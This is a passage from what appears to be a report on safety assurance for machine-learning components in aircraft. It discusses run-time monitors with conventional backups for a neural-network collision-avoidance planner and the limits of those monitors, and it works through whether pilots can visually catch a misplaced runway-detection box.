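Cofer describes a collision-avoidance demonstration at Collins in which a neural network proposed a route around another aircraft and a conventional planner proposed an alternative. Run-time assurance software predicted where both aircraft would go under each plan and used the predictions to choose between the plans. One of the tests used a deliberately defective network. The software did not need information about how the network had chosen its route, because it only had to calculate whether the two aircraft would come too close. The technique therefore suits learned components whose outputs have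 consequences that a conventional program can calculate.

Fenn and colleagues find the evidence that run-time assurance works well in aviation compelling, but they doubt that every learned component can meet the conditions for dropping a monitored function from level A to level C. A developer can take this reduction only once in a design, and both the monitor and the backup must meet level A. Engineers may be able to stop the component's failures from disabling the monitor, but it is unclear whether a monitor can detect all of those failures under all operating conditions. A monitor can calculate the distance between two known positions, but it cannot easily detect that a camera network has missed an aircraft whose position is unknown. A monitor can also fail if it shares inputs with the network. If both use a position that another aircraft has broadcast incorrectly, the monitor will approve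 a dangerous route.

Engineers also have to decide what the backup should do. A conventional backup planner that takes a wider route around traffic wastes some fuel. A backup for a landing system might only be able to abandon the approach, which pilots would not accept on every tenth flight.

Of the remedies here, run-time assurance replaces the person most completely. Its monitor detects the error and its backup corrects it, so the safety case does not need a human miss rate for the errors that the monitor covers, though the person may still have to deal with the rest. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) reports on a three-year US project that assessed run-time assurance among other techniques. It recommends further research on real-time monitoring and on how people interact with these systems.

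### Outputs that people can check at a glance

Some learned outputs are easier to check than a rare-disease diagnosis. When a network draws a box around a runway in a camera image, the pilot can compare the box with the image directly. If the box surrounds a car park instead, the pilot can see the error without an explanation or any knowledge of the network, because pilots recognise runways in clear weather better than most networks do.

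Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis supports this. In the same set of experiments as the fake hotel reviews, the AI identified birds in photographs with 73% accuracy and people with 81%, while together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. This may also explain why the very experienced aneurysm readers ignored the false alarms.

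How easily a pilot can spot a misplaced box depends on the size of the error and the distance to the runway. Suppose the camera covers 40 degrees and the picture is 20 centimetres wide, so one degree takes up 5 millimetres. A runway 45 metres wide, seen from three nautical miles, covers about half a degree. A box that is a full runway width to one side is only 2.3 millimetres out of place, which a busy pilot could easily overlook. From half a nautical mile, the same error is 14 millimetres and hard to miss, but at ordinary approach speeds the aircraft is then less than half a minute from the runway.

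The box also reveals only some of the network's errors. If the system calculates the distance to the runway from the same image and shows it as a number, that number can be wrong even when the box is correctly placed. A developer could claim credit for the pilot catching errors in the box's position once the aircraft is close enough that trials show pilots notice them, but would need a different safeguard for the number.
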